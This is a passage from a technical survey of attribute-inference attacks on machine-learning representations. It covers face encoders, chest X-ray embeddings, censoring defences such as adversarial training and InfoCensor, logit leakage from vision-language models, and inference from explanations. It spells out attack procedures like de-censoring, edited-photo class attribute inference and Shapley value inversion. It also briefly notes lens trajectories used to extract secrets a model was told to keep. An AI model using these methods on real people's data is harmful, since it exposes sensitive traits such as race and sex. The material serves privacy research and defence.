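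In *ML-Doctor*, Liu and colleagues found even larger differences between convolutional networks. On UTKFace they reversed the usual task, training models to classify race and attacking them to infer gender. The attack's accuracy was about 0.80 against ResNet-18, and between 0.79 and 0.81 against a simple network with two convolutional layers. Against VGG19, a much deeper network, it was between 0.54 and 0.55, little better than guessing. The simple network and VGG19 classified race with 82% and 83% accuracy, so a model's accuracy on its task did not indicate how much it leaked.

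The experiments showed no clear relation between a model's complexity and the attack's accuracy. Results for CelebA ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 across the networks, but they are harder to interpret. The task combined heavy make-up, smiling and an open mouth, and the attribute combined sex and age. Make-up is strongly related to sex, so the task label already contained part of what the attack recovered.

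### Leakage without memorisation

Membership inference works best on models that have overfitted, meaning they do much better on their training data than on new data. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of attribute inference, by contrast, had no clear relation to overfitting and changed only slightly when they trained a model for longer. This makes sense because the attack relies on general features that work on any input and doesn't need the model to have memorized any individual.

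It also means a defence designed to protect training data may not help. Liu and colleagues trained the simple network on UTKFace with DP-SGD, a method that limits the influence of each training example and adds noise. Membership inference fell from 0.66 to 0.50, no better than guessing, but attribute inference fell only from 0.79–0.81 to 0.72–0.78. Accuracy on race fell from 82% to 70% or lower.

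In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) attached small classifiers to fixed encoders for chest X-rays. For each patient, they measured how clearly the embedding revealed age, race and sex, and how easily an attacker could tell that the patient was in the classifier's training data. On their main dataset, none of the 72 correlations between the two measures was larger than 0.035 in either direction, so patients whose race or sex was easy to infer were not especially easy to identify as members of the training data. This result applies only to the small classifiers, since the study did not test membership in the encoders' own training data.

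### When the attack model is at fault

Several results from the past two years show how easily an evaluation can miss a leak. In their 2025 paper on combining attacks, Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tried to infer whether a picture showed an animal. The class determines the answer, so the attack should have been easy. It scored 0.500 with unadjusted auxiliary data and 0.894 after they rebalanced that data to offset uneven proportions of animals. The failed attack's F1 score was 0.667, exactly what an attack gets by answering "yes" to every picture in a balanced test. These experiments don't test overlearning, because the attribute follows from the task label, but they show that an attack can fail completely on a representation that contains the answer.

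Which attack model works can depend on the attribute. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) covers encoders trained to match X-rays with written reports. All of them revealed sex and age. For race, a nearest-neighbour attack, which looks up the most similar known patients, did little better than guessing on almost every encoder, and a linear classifier failed on some, but a small neural network still worked. In *TEMPER* (2026), on embeddings from face recognition systems, a nearest-neighbour attack was the strongest for gender and a neural network the strongest for ethnicity, so testing only one kind of attack would have underestimated one of the two leaks.

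*TEMPER* also describes a check against the opposite error. The researchers shuffled the attribute labels between people 1,000 times, keeping each person's images together, to see how the attack scored when there was no real leakage to find.

### Recent encoders for medical images

Askari and Golnari tested encoders of the kind that hospitals now use as a starting point for many tasks. BiomedCLIP learned from biomedical images and their captions, DINOv2 from general photographs and RAD-DINO from X-rays. Askari and Golnari averaged each patient's embeddings, gave the result to a linear classifier and measured the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

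| Encoder | Age group | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Sex can be predicted almost perfectly from two of the encoders, which is unsurprising for images of the chest. Race is harder to predict, but clinicians can't read it from an X-ray at all, so even a score of 0.68 exceeds what a doctor could do. DINOv2 had no training specific to medicine and still scored higher than BiomedCLIP on all three attributes. RAD-DINO's scores may be a little high because its training data included these X-rays, and an adversary with only one image of a patient would do worse than these averages.

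The type of image can matter as much as the encoder. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.99 for predicting sex from the representations of DINOv2 versions, depending on the setting. A vendor who tests an encoder on one kind of scan can't assume that the result holds for another.

### Correlated attributes

Attributes in natural data are correlated, and an attack uses any correlation that improves its accuracy. If people of one race in a face dataset tend to be younger, or were photographed in different lighting, an attack on race may rely partly on age or lighting. It still exposes the people whose race it infers, but its accuracy may drop sharply on photos from another source.

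A strong correlation between attribute and task can alone explain a very good attack. In the X-rays that He and colleagues used, 88% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone can therefore give an AUROC of about 0.89, so an attack on the embeddings that scored 0.88 might show no leakage beyond the diagnosis.

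To correct for this, they measure the attack separately among patients with the same diagnosis. They compare a patient who has a collapsed lung and a tube only with patients who have a collapsed lung and no tube, so the diagnosis cannot help the attack. They then average the scores across diagnoses, weighting each by its number of pairs. If the average is above 0.5 by more than chance would produce, the embedding contains information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Few of the experiments on faces and scenes include this check, though most of the data sets have the labels for it.

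A related problem is that the same person may appear in both the auxiliary data and the test data. CelebA has about 20 photos of each celebrity, and Zhang et al. and *ML-Doctor* split it at random by image. An attack model could then recognise some test faces from its auxiliary data and recall their sex or race, which would not work on a stranger. He et al. kept all photos of each person on the same side of the split, and *TEMPER* tested on different people from a different collection. Those designs give a better estimate of what an adversary could learn about someone new.

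### Attributes labelled by people

Race in these data sets is a recorded label. In a face collection it is usually an annotator's impression of the photo, so the attack has to reproduce a judgement made from the same pixels. That is easier than predicting how people describe themselves, and high accuracy on it doesn't show that the encoder reveals ancestry or self-identified race. Askari and Golnari used patients' own descriptions, but in coarse categories that folded Hispanic ethnicity into the racial groups, and they left out patients recorded as "Unknown" or "Other". *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of language-model representations of clinical text, uses the term "recorded race" for the field in a patient's electronic file.

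Mistakes in the labels usually make an attack look weaker than it is. If an attack on a yes/no attribute is right 90% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. But mistakes that follow a pattern can make an attack look stronger. If annotators relied mainly on skin tone, an attack that uses only skin tone would agree with them even where both were wrong.

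He and colleagues chose their chest X-rays partly for this reason. Experts had marked the chest tubes directly on the images, whereas the labels in several larger public collections come from written radiology reports. A chest tube is also either present or absent, which makes it a better test of an attack than race, though leaking it is less worrying.

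## Experiments on removing an attribute and then attacking again

Ordinary training leaves attributes such as race and identity readable in a representation. Developers who want to hide one usually use censoring, which trains the encoder so that the attribute is hard to predict from its representation. A low attack score during that training is weak evidence that the attribute is hidden, because the encoder has adapted to that particular attacker. Researchers therefore freeze the trained encoder, train a new attack model on its representations, and compare the result with the same attack on an uncensored encoder.

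The adversary has the advantage of going last, because representations in a breached database don't change and someone can attack them again years later with a better method.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The most common form of censoring adds a third network to the training. Besides the encoder E and the classifier C, there is a simulated attacker D, which receives the representation and predicts the attribute. Song and Shmatikov write the aim as

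min over E and C, max over D, of the average of [γ · log D(s | z) − log C(y | z)]

D(s | z) is the probability the simulated attacker gives to the true attribute value, C(y | z) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct task label, and γ sets the weight on hiding the attribute. Training D raises the expression, and training E and C lowers it.

Suppose the attribute has two values, γ is 1, and for one face D gives the true value a probability of 0.9 while C gives the correct label 0.8. With natural logarithms, the expression is 0.12. If the encoder changes so that D's probability drops to 0.5 and C's stays the same, the expression falls to −0.47, so training favours the change. Many systems do this by gradient reversal, which computes how the encoder's weights should change to help the simulated attacker, then flips the sign before applying the change.

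A lower value of the expression does not always mean that the attribute is better hidden. The expression would fall further still, to −2.08, if D gave the true value a probability of only 0.1, but an attacker who is wrong nine times in ten about a yes/no attribute can recover it by reversing the answers. An encoder can therefore lower the expression for a while by swapping the two groups' representations instead of mixing them, until D relearns which is which. A variant called maximum-entropy training avoids this by rewarding the encoder when the simulated attacker gives every value the same probability.

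### Penalising the information itself

The other method in Song and Shmatikov's tests has no simulated attacker. It maximises

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z) − λ · I(S; Z)

The first two terms are the information bottleneck, and the third penalizes the encoder for keeping information about the named attribute. The method estimates that information with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the representation and the true attribute, as in Razeghi and colleagues' work on coloured digits.

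### What new attackers recovered

Song and Shmatikov censored the encoders from their seven overlearning experiments and attacked them again. They trained the new attack model from scratch on the frozen representations, using the same two-layer design as the simulated attacker. The table gives the results as percentages, and "adversarial" means training against a simulated attacker. There are no results for the information penalty on the two text collections.

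| Data and attribute | Task, uncensored | Task, adversarial | Task, information penalty | Attack, uncensored | Attack, adversarial | Attack, information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, age | 84.33 | 80.16 | 82.63 | 32.52 | 32.00 | 26.60 |
| UTKFace, race | 90.38 | 90.15 | 88.15 | 62.18 | 53.28 | 53.30 |
| FaceScrub, identity | 98.77 | 97.90 | 97.66 | 33.65 | 30.23 | 10.61 |
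| Places365, scene type | 91.41 | 90.84 | 89.82 | 31.03 | 12.56 | 2.29 |
| Twitter, author | 76.22 | 57.97 | – | 38.46 | 34.27 | – |
| Yelp, author | 57.81 | 56.79 | – | 33.09 | 27.32 | – |
| PIPA, same photo | 77.34 | 52.02 | 29.64 | 87.95 | 69.96 | 82.02 |

Adversarial censoring barely protected identity in FaceScrub, where the attack still identified the right person out of 500 in 30.23% of cases. The information penalty cut that to 10.61% and lowered gender accuracy by about one point. The attack's success rate was still nearly four times the highest possible from knowing only the person's gender.

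The results were worst on PIPA, a dataset of photographs of people. The information penalty reduced accuracy on the main task, recognising the person, from 77.34% to 29.64%, yet the attack was still right 82.02% of the time, against a majority baseline of 68.50%. Adversarial censoring brought the attack close to that baseline but lowered main-task accuracy by 25 points. On Twitter, it lowered main-task accuracy by 18 points and the attack's accuracy by only four.

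Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress what a model has overlearned, but their own results are more mixed. On Places365, the information penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 31.03% to 2.29% while lowering task accuracy by less than two percentage points. The penalty probably did not remove the attribute completely, since blind guessing would be right even less often, but it removed most of the leak.

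Stronger censoring didn't reliably help. On FaceScrub and Twitter, raising γ damaged the main task while barely weakening the attack, if at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, a higher γ made the attack more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suspect this happens because the simulated attacker overpowers the rest of the training. With the information penalty, raising β weakened the attack but could also stop the model from learning its task. Raising λ, the weight on the attribute itself, stopped the model from learning its task on three datasets without weakening the attack.

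### How logistic regression flattered an earlier defence

Song and Shmatikov blame logistic regression for the low scores in an earlier study, a 2017 paper by Qizhe Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues trained their encoder against a neural network but then tested it with logistic regression, which can only compare a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation with a threshold.

A linear attack can miss an attribute that a neural network recovers. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1. For women the two numbers are always equal, and for men they always differ. Each number is 1 half the time in both groups, so neither predicts gender by itself, and no weighted sum separates the groups. Logistic regression trained on this data is right about 50% of the time. A tiny neural network can check whether the two numbers match and is right every time.

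Adversarial training against a neural network pushes an encoder to remove the simple patterns first. Logistic regression can use only those patterns, so testing with a weaker attacker than the one used in training will nearly always make the defence look good.

### De-censoring

Using the same design for the simulated attacker and the new attacker is fairer, but an adversary may do even better. Song and Shmatikov built an attack called de-censoring, which needs only the auxiliary data and query access of the ordinary attack.

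1. The adversary trains a network of their own on the auxiliary images to predict the attribute. Nobody has censored this network, so its inner layers represent the attribute clearly.
2. They pass each auxiliary image through both networks and obtain two representations, the censored z and their own z_aux.
3. They train a small transformation T to minimise ‖T(z) − z_aux‖², so that a censored representation turns into something like an uncensored one.
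4. They train the attack model on T(z) alongside the transformation, then apply both to the representation they want to attack.

On adversarially censored FaceScrub images, this raised identity inference accuracy from 30.23% to 40.37%, a gain of 10.14 points (the paper prints 12.24). The ordinary attack reached 33.65% on uncensored representations, which is lower than the 40.37% achieved here despite censoring.

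The higher score doesn't mean that censoring made the encoder leak more. The 33.65% on uncensored representations comes from the simpler attack, and de-censoring might have improved on it. The transformation also receives only z, so it can't add information about the person. The information behind the 40.37% was already in the representation when the ordinary attack scored 30.23%, and the extra network only gave the attack model a better target to learn from.

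The gains elsewhere were smaller. Against adversarial censoring, race inference on UTKFace rose from 53.28% to 59.38% and scene inference on Places365 from 12.56% to 19.71%, both still below the uncensored figures. Gains against the information penalty were smaller still, with identity inference rising from 10.61% to 16.40%, race from 53.30% to 54.31%, and scene type from 2.29% to 3.10%. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the β term, which makes the encoder discard information about the input as a whole and so leaves less for a transformation to use.

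### Censoring the wrong layer

Developers usually censor the last layer, but in split inference the device may transmit an earlier layer's output, and an adversary with a copy of the model can use any layer. Song and Shmatikov therefore censored each of the five layers of the FaceScrub gender classifier in turn. They repeated their retraining experiment for identity, starting from each layer and comparing the result with a network trained from scratch.

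Censoring the last layer at γ = 1 lowered gender accuracy by only 0.86 points, but an adversary who started from the third convolutional layer still identified people 5.59 points more accurately than one who started from scratch. Censoring the first convolutional layer at γ = 0.5 lowered gender accuracy by 1.66 points and removed nearly all of the adversary's advantage, whichever layer the adversary started from. Censoring that layer at γ = 1 lowered gender accuracy by 45.25 points. A developer can apparently protect the early layers, but only within a narrow range of settings.

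### Hiding one attribute while others leak

In all these tests, the attacker targets the attribute that the developer chose to hide. Stadler and colleagues also trained a classifier for each of 12 attributes in LFWA+ and attacked the other attributes, using the random forest and five repetitions described in the section on measurement.

They then compared the attacker's inference gain on an attribute, measured over the label-only baseline, with the model's gain on its own task, measured over always guessing the most common label. For every task, at least one attribute had a larger gain than the task. A model trained to detect smiling leaked whether a person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces leaked gender.

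Stadler and colleagues next censored the attribute that leaked most for each task, using gradient reversal with a strength of 100, and repeated the attacks. Leakage of the censored attribute fell, but leakage of other attributes could rise, and for every task some other attribute still had a larger gain than the task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. They present the results as heat maps, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

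Maximum-entropy training gave a similar result on Adult, a set of census records, where the task was to predict income. The attacker's gain was larger than the model's for two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex).

Their yardstick is easy to exceed when the task label is unbalanced. If 80% of faces have the same label, even a perfect classifier gains only 0.32 bits over guessing. An attack on an evenly split attribute would exceed that with 62.5% accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that censoring one attribute doesn't protect the rest, as their theorems suggest, but exceeding the yardstick doesn't by itself make a leak serious.

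### Attribute unlearning

Papers on several later defences report much better results. *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) aims to remove an attribute from a model that has already learned it. Its definition of unlearning requires the model's representations to have the same distribution as those of a model trained on data without the attribute.

The method they built works during training, however. It splits the network at a middle layer and trains the lower half to minimise

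α · [−I(X; Z) + γ · I(S; Z)]

so that the representation keeps as much as possible about the image except the attribute. A small side network estimates both quantities. Removal after training in the literal sense is closer to the transformation of finished chest X-ray embeddings in the section on theory, which guarantees protection only against linear attacks.

In practice, Guo and colleagues replace this aim with a combination of three terms, −λ₁ · I(X; Z) − λ₂ · I(Y; Z) − λ₃ · I(S; Z). Their stated conditions require λ₃ to be zero or positive, but a positive λ₃ would reward the encoder for keeping the attribute. Removing it requires a negative λ₃, which they presumably used in the experiments.

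The attacker after removal was a newly trained 18-layer network. On FairFace, a set of faces balanced across seven racial groups, its accuracy on race fell from 31.07% to 13.52%, slightly below the 14.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the intended task, classifying gender, fell from 83.30% to 79.50%. On CelebA, the attacker's accuracy on sex fell from 63.91% to 51.42%, while accuracy on detecting smiles fell by less than one point.

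The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the attack missed something, even though a large new network seems a demanding test. The task was to tell living things from objects, and the attribute was the class. Six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles, so someone who knows only whether a picture shows an animal can answer "cat" for every animal and "car" for everything else, and be right 20% of the time. After unlearning, the model still told living things from objects with 93.51% accuracy, so an attacker who used its answers this way could name the class about 19% of the time. The 18-layer attacker managed 10.95%, about the same as blind guessing. It must have failed to find information that the model's own classifier was using from the same representation.

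(The paper's description of the data has the task and the attribute the other way round. That would be worse for the test, because an attacker who is right about a yes/no attribute only 11% of the time can reverse the answers and be right 89% of the time.)

The low scores on faces may therefore also partly reflect a weak attacker. Guo and colleagues did not try de-censoring or a second type of attack model.

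### A fall to 55% on toy data

Zhang and colleagues (2024) study encoders that must also resist adversarial examples. The encoder should minimise I(S; Z), maximise I(X; Z | S), and keep I(X′; Z′ | S) high for the worst slightly altered input X′. The second aim is to keep everything about the input except the attribute, so the representation can serve tasks the developer hasn't thought of. A weight α controls how much privacy matters.

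The toy data consists of points on two circles, side by side. The task is to predict which circle a point lies on, and the attribute is whether it lies in the upper or lower half. An attacker inferred the half with 99% accuracy without the privacy objective and 55% with it, where guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy on the task also fell, from 99% to 85%. Privacy and accuracy don't have to conflict here, because the two circles have identical halves and the attribute is independent of the label. An encoder that sent only which circle the input belongs to would score 100% on the task and leak nothing about the attribute. The drop in accuracy comes from the training method, or from also requiring the encoder to preserve the rest of the input and resist altered inputs.

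The results on real data follow the same pattern.

| Data and attribute | Guessing | Attack, α = 0 | Attack, largest α | Task, α = 0 | Task, largest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 50% | 81% | 57% | 91% | 81% |
| Loans, race | 70% | 92% | 71% | 74% | 66% |
| Adult, gender | 55% | 88% | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Adult, marital status | 56% | 70% | 57% | 71% | 59% |

The attack does little better than guessing in every row, and task performance drops by 5 to 12 points. It is doubtful that the model is still useful on Adult, because about three quarters of the people in the standard version earn under $50,000. Unless Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the dataset, predicting under $50,000 for everyone would outperform the model at every setting.

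Setting aside resistance to altered inputs and comparing the methods at the same 88% task accuracy on CelebA, an attack could recover gender with 71% accuracy from the paper's own method and 70% from DeepObfuscator, an adversarial method. Much of the apparent protection in the table therefore comes with lower task accuracy.

The only attack model Zhang and colleagues describe is the simulated attacker used in training, a network of two small layers. They also assume that the adversary can't use the encoder, which rules out building labelled pairs by querying it. Their results show that the encoder learned to defeat the simulated attacker. It is still unknown whether the 55% or 57% would hold against a larger attacker trained afterwards on the frozen representations, and Song and Shmatikov's identity results are a reason to expect that it would recover some of the attribute.

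### Adding noise before the representation leaves the device

The most convincing defence against de-censoring adds noise on the user's device. Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, minimise

task loss + λ · I(S; Z) + κ · I(S; Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the model's prediction. The device draws the numbers it sends at random, as in Atashin and colleagues' experiments, and the noise stays on after training. Zheng and Li point out that the information-penalty method Song and Shmatikov attacked turns it off when the model is in use, which lets the encoder give nearly every input its own exact list of numbers again.

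They also estimate I(S; Z) from formulas for mixtures of bell curves, without a simulated attacker or any other extra network. For a yes/no attribute with equally common values, they prove that no attacker can be more accurate than

½ · (1 + √(1 − (1 − I)²))

where I is the mutual information I(S; Z) in bits. At 0.01 bits the limit is 57%, but at 0.1 bits it is already 72%. A useful guarantee thus needs almost complete removal and a very good estimate of a very small number.

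Zheng and Li then ran the ordinary attack and de-censoring with eight settings each and reported the best result for each. The table shows the de-censoring results.

| Data and attribute | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial censoring | Attack, noise and penalty | Task, no defence | Task, noise and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, race | 68.40% | 63.96% | 49.20% | 54.12% | 54.10% |
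| UTKFace, gender | 82.62% | 78.28% | 60.95% | 54.12% | 54.51% |
| Twitter, author | 47.14% | 36.64% | 26.22% | 87.58% | 85.65% |
| Health records, age | 29.97% | 29.71% | 20.97% | 83.11% | 81.95% |

De-censoring, the stronger attack, scored within half a point of the ordinary attack against the noisy representations. More auxiliary data didn't clearly help the attacker, although it did against the undefended model. The defence lowered task accuracy by less than two points in every row. These results are the best evidence here that censoring can work.

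Some leakage remains. Zheng and Li don't give baselines, but Song and Shmatikov report that the most common race makes up 42.52% of the same face collection, so an attack with 49.20% accuracy still gains about 0.2 bits, compared with 0.7 bits before removal. Some of the remaining leakage may be fundamental. The Twitter task is again to predict the author's age. If the 22 authors were equally prolific and fell into five age groups, knowing the age group alone would let someone name the author 23% of the time.

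The defence can also cover more than one named attribute, which partly answers the objection from Stadler and colleagues. When one encoder had to hide both gender and race, the ordinary attack inferred gender with 62.72% accuracy and race with 49.70%. This protection was only slightly weaker than when each attribute was hidden separately. The defence still does not deliberately protect attributes that were not named.

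Each attack in these tests uses one representation, so the tests don't cover attacks that average out fresh noise. If a phone sends the same photo four times, the server can average the four representations and halve the noise. The many nearly identical frames of a video call would give it far more to average. A device could avoid this by reusing the same noise for the same input, though near-copies would still be a problem.

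### Removing redundant information so that less noise is enough

Noise does the most damage when the device can run only a small part of the model, because early layers still contain nearly the whole image and the noise has to cover all of it. In *InfoDecom*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2026) argue that much of that noise is wasted on details the task never uses, so they remove those details before adding noise.

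Their defence has three steps. The device divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as 64 frequencies, and discards the strongest low frequencies, which carry most of what a person sees. Training then minimises

task loss + λ · (average squared distance between the representations of different images)

which pulls the representations together unless the task needs them apart. Finally the device adds random noise with a spread of

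σ = det(JᵀJ)^(1/2d) ÷ (e^F · √(2πe))

Here J is a table of how strongly each number in the representation responds to each number in the input, d is the size of the input, and F is the leakage level that the developer allows. If the representation responds half as strongly to every part of the input, the required noise also halves. The benefit comes from reducing the response to details that the task doesn't need. Scaling down the whole representation would not help, because the task's signal would shrink along with the noise.

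Deng and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer network with only its first layer on the device. On CIFAR-10, at the same permitted leakage, the frequency step raised accuracy from 62.73% to 73.29%. The error of an attacker's reconstructed pictures was almost the same, at 0.0849 without the step and 0.0843 with it. This supports the argument that removing redundant detail first lets less noise meet the same leakage target.

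The noise contributed little in that test. Without it, the reconstruction error was 0.0826 and accuracy was 72.74%. Discarding 23 of the 64 frequencies instead of 10 raised the error much more, to 0.1497, and reduced accuracy to 69.05%. The noise mainly provides the formal guarantee about how accurately anyone can rebuild the input.

An attribute attack doesn't need to reconstruct the image. Deng and colleagues state that they treat the image's visual recognisability as private, not any particular attribute, and they tested one reconstruction attack. They kept the high frequencies because these are hard for people to see but still let a network classify the picture. An attacker's network could use the same frequencies to classify race or sex. CelebA, their other dataset, labels every photo by sex, so training a new attack model on the defended representations would be an easy way to test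 this.

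## What model interfaces in use reveal

Most of the attacks described so far start from the output of an inner layer, but users of a commercial model usually see only its answer, perhaps with a few scores or an explanation. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn about an image from such scores when the question needs only a one-word answer.

### Hidden states, the tuned lens and logits

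The experiments used three vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6-7B. The question was always whether a certain object was in the image, so the answer conveyed at most one bit.

Each of these models has between 33 and 41 layers. Every layer adds to a list of several thousand numbers, and the list after any one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one). This score is the token's logit:

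logit(t) = w(t) · h

Here h is the final hidden state after rescaling, and w(t) is a fixed list of weights for token t. The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products. The model then converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. Every logit is computed from the same h, so someone who sees 36 logits has 36 different measurements of it, although the answer depends mainly on the logits for "Yes" and "No".

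The tuned lens applies the same scoring to earlier layers. For each layer it learns a matrix A and a list of numbers b that convert that layer's hidden state into the form the last layer would produce:

logit at an earlier layer = w(t) · (A h + b)

Tracking "Yes" and "No" through every layer gives a trajectory with two numbers per layer. Earlier research used such trajectories to extract facts that a model was instructed to keep secret. Computing a trajectory requires full access to the model, but many services show users the final logits.

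### What the scores revealed about the object in question

The main test used 2,400 computer-drawn scenes from the CLEVR collection. Each scene has three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked about every object in each scene and about an equal number of absent ones. They then trained linear attack models to predict properties of the scenes and tested them on scenes not used in training.

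The table shows how well the attack recovered the colour of the object in question from Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing has a balanced accuracy of 0.12.

| What the attacker sees | Balanced accuracy | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 2.8 bits |
| Top two logits ("Yes" and "No") | 0.14 | 0.2 bits |
| About as many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 2.8 bits |
| The same set of tokens, but only the 20 highest logits visible | 0.37 | 1.6 bits |
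| A larger set of tokens, but only the 20 highest logits visible | 0.48 | 2.0 bits |

The last two rows simulate an ordinary commercial interface, which returns only the 20 highest token scores with each answer. The attack model needs scores for a fixed set of tokens, so the researchers replaced each missing score with the lowest visible one, which is the highest value the missing score could have. A larger fixed set helps because the top 20 tokens differ between answers. Developers who run an open model with vLLM, a popular serving program, can expose as many logits as they like, so the 0.84 is realistic for some services.

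The figures for colour overstate the leak somewhat. Nearly three quarters of the questions described the object with one adjective and a noun, as in "yellow sphere", and an attacker who knows that question already knows the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore looked separately at properties that the question left out. An attacker who could see all the relevant logits could still predict these with high accuracy from half as many logits as the model has layers, though less accurately than properties the question mentioned.

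More logits didn't always make the attack more accurate. For one of the models, accuracy on colour was 0.64 with one logit per layer, 0.76 with five per layer and 0.17 with fifteen. The largest set includes all the logits in the smaller ones, so it can't contain less information. The attack model probably overfitted when it had hundreds of inputs, and a stronger attack model might have kept the accuracy high.

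The top two logits revealed how much noise the researchers had added to an image. This is hardly a leak, because noise affects the answer itself by making these models more likely to answer "No".

### What they revealed about the background

The background objects in the scene are irrelevant to the question. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the attacker sees every logit in the set. The first row gives the average error in counting the background objects, so lower is better for the attacker. The other rows give the accuracy in predicting which colours, shapes, materials and sizes occur among them.

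| Property of the background | Guessing | Best hidden layer | Top two logits | One logit per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects (error) | 2.00 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 1.37 |
| Colours | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Materials | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sizes | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These numbers don't support Fedzechkina and colleagues' description of the hidden states as predicting the background with near-ceiling accuracy. The logits revealed some information about colours, shapes and the number of objects, but none about materials or sizes. With only 20 logits visible, accuracy on the background was close to chance. A typical interface therefore leaks a good deal about the queried object but very little about the rest of the picture.

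They also compared the final logits with a trajectory of the same length. The two revealed about the same amount about the queried object, but the trajectory generally revealed more about the background. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the error in counting objects was 0.94 using the trajectory and 1.34 using the logits.

The patterns were similar on MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs, where one test was to infer whether the image contained a person when the question was about something else. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat colour and material as stand-ins for sensitive attributes such as race and gender, but didn't test those directly.

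### The cost of the attack and who could use it

The attack model needs few training queries. In a test on two CLEVR properties, its accuracy was above chance after only 100 queries, even with 20 visible logits, and levelled off at around 5,000. That many queries cost little on any commercial service. Once trained, the attack needs only one query per new image.

The harder requirement is seeing the scores for someone else's image. A person who uploads their own photo learns nothing new from this attack. The danger is greater where a service answers questions about private images the user cannot see, or where an app passes the scores to another company for logging. Showing only "Yes" or "No" in such a system would reveal much less than also returning the scores.

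Hiding the scores may not stop the leak completely. If a model samples tokens according to their probabilities, someone who repeats the question can estimate those probabilities from how often each token appears. Fedzechkina and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. It would probably be slow, because the attack relies on many tokens that the model almost never picks, and a token with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 answers.

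Asking for a single word may also favour the attacker. *The First to Know*, an earlier study of vision-language models, found that the logits for the first token of a reply contain enough information to detect unanswerable or deceptive questions, and that this information gradually disappears from the logits of later tokens.

### Face-recognition scores

Scores can also reveal information about the people a model has learned to recognise. In a face-recognition system, each known person is a class with its own logit. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, inferred what those people look like from the model's scores on pictures of strangers.

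To find out the hair colour of person 17, the adversary takes a public photo of someone else and uses an image generator to make four versions meant to differ only in hair colour. They submit all four to the model and record the logit for person 17 each time. Suppose the logits are 2.3 for brown hair, 2.1 for black, 1.5 for grey and 1.2 for blond. The adversary adds the difference between the two highest, 0.2, to brown's total and adds nothing to the others. They repeat this with about 100 sets of edited photos and pick the colour with the largest total. The edits sometimes change more than the hair, for example by making a grey-haired person look older, and using many photos helps average out these errors.

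Against a 101-layer network trained on CelebA, the attack was right about 94% of the time on gender and on whether the person wore glasses, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% of the time on racial appearance and 82% on hair colour, compared with 25% for guessing. An attack that needed full access to the network did better on gender and hair colour but worse on glasses.

Struppek and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Attack accuracy on gender rose from 93.1% to 96.6%, even though those networks were about five percentage points worse at recognising people. They suggest that resistant networks rely more on features that people can also see, such as hair, and sensitive attributes are often visible too.

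The researchers had trained these models themselves, under conditions that favoured the attack. They included equal numbers of people with each attribute value and removed photos in which someone's attribute differed from that in their other photos. The labels for racial appearance came from another classifier. The attack also needs a score for the person of interest, so a door lock that only opens or stays shut would give the adversary far less information.

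A model's answer alone can narrow down an attribute if the adversary knows the rest of a person's record. *Robust Privacy* gives the example of an app that recommends insulin, where someone who knows a user's other details can work out which values of body mass index fit the recommendation. In an experiment with one numerical attribute, the range of values that fitted the answer had a median length of 23.5. A defence that takes a majority vote over the model's answers to many noisy copies of the input raised the median to 30.

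### Explanations

Some services explain their predictions, for example by stating how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered a credit score. *SoK* covers 25 studies of attacks that use such explanations, and four of these recover private inputs or attributes.

A common type of explanation uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among the input features. For a linear model, under the usual assumptions, the value for one feature is

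Shapley value = weight × (the person's value − the average value)

Suppose a lender's score falls by half a point for every year of age, and the average applicant is 40. If a customer's report shows that age lowered their score by 10 points, the customer must be 60, since −10 = −0.5 × (60 − 40). An attacker who doesn't know the weight on age or the average can work out both by submitting two invented applications, with ages 30 and 50, and seeing the reported values of +5 and −5. Toma and Kikuchi, in a study reviewed in *SoK*, showed that exact Shapley values for a linear model let an attacker recover the input without error.

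Commercial explanation services usually return approximate values for more complex models. Luo and colleagues evaluated an attack on such services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker sends their own records to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then uses another customer's explanation report to estimate that customer's data. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the attack worked best at recovering the most important features. Of the research reviewed here, this study comes closest to a test of deployed explanation tools, but Luo and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to another customer's report.

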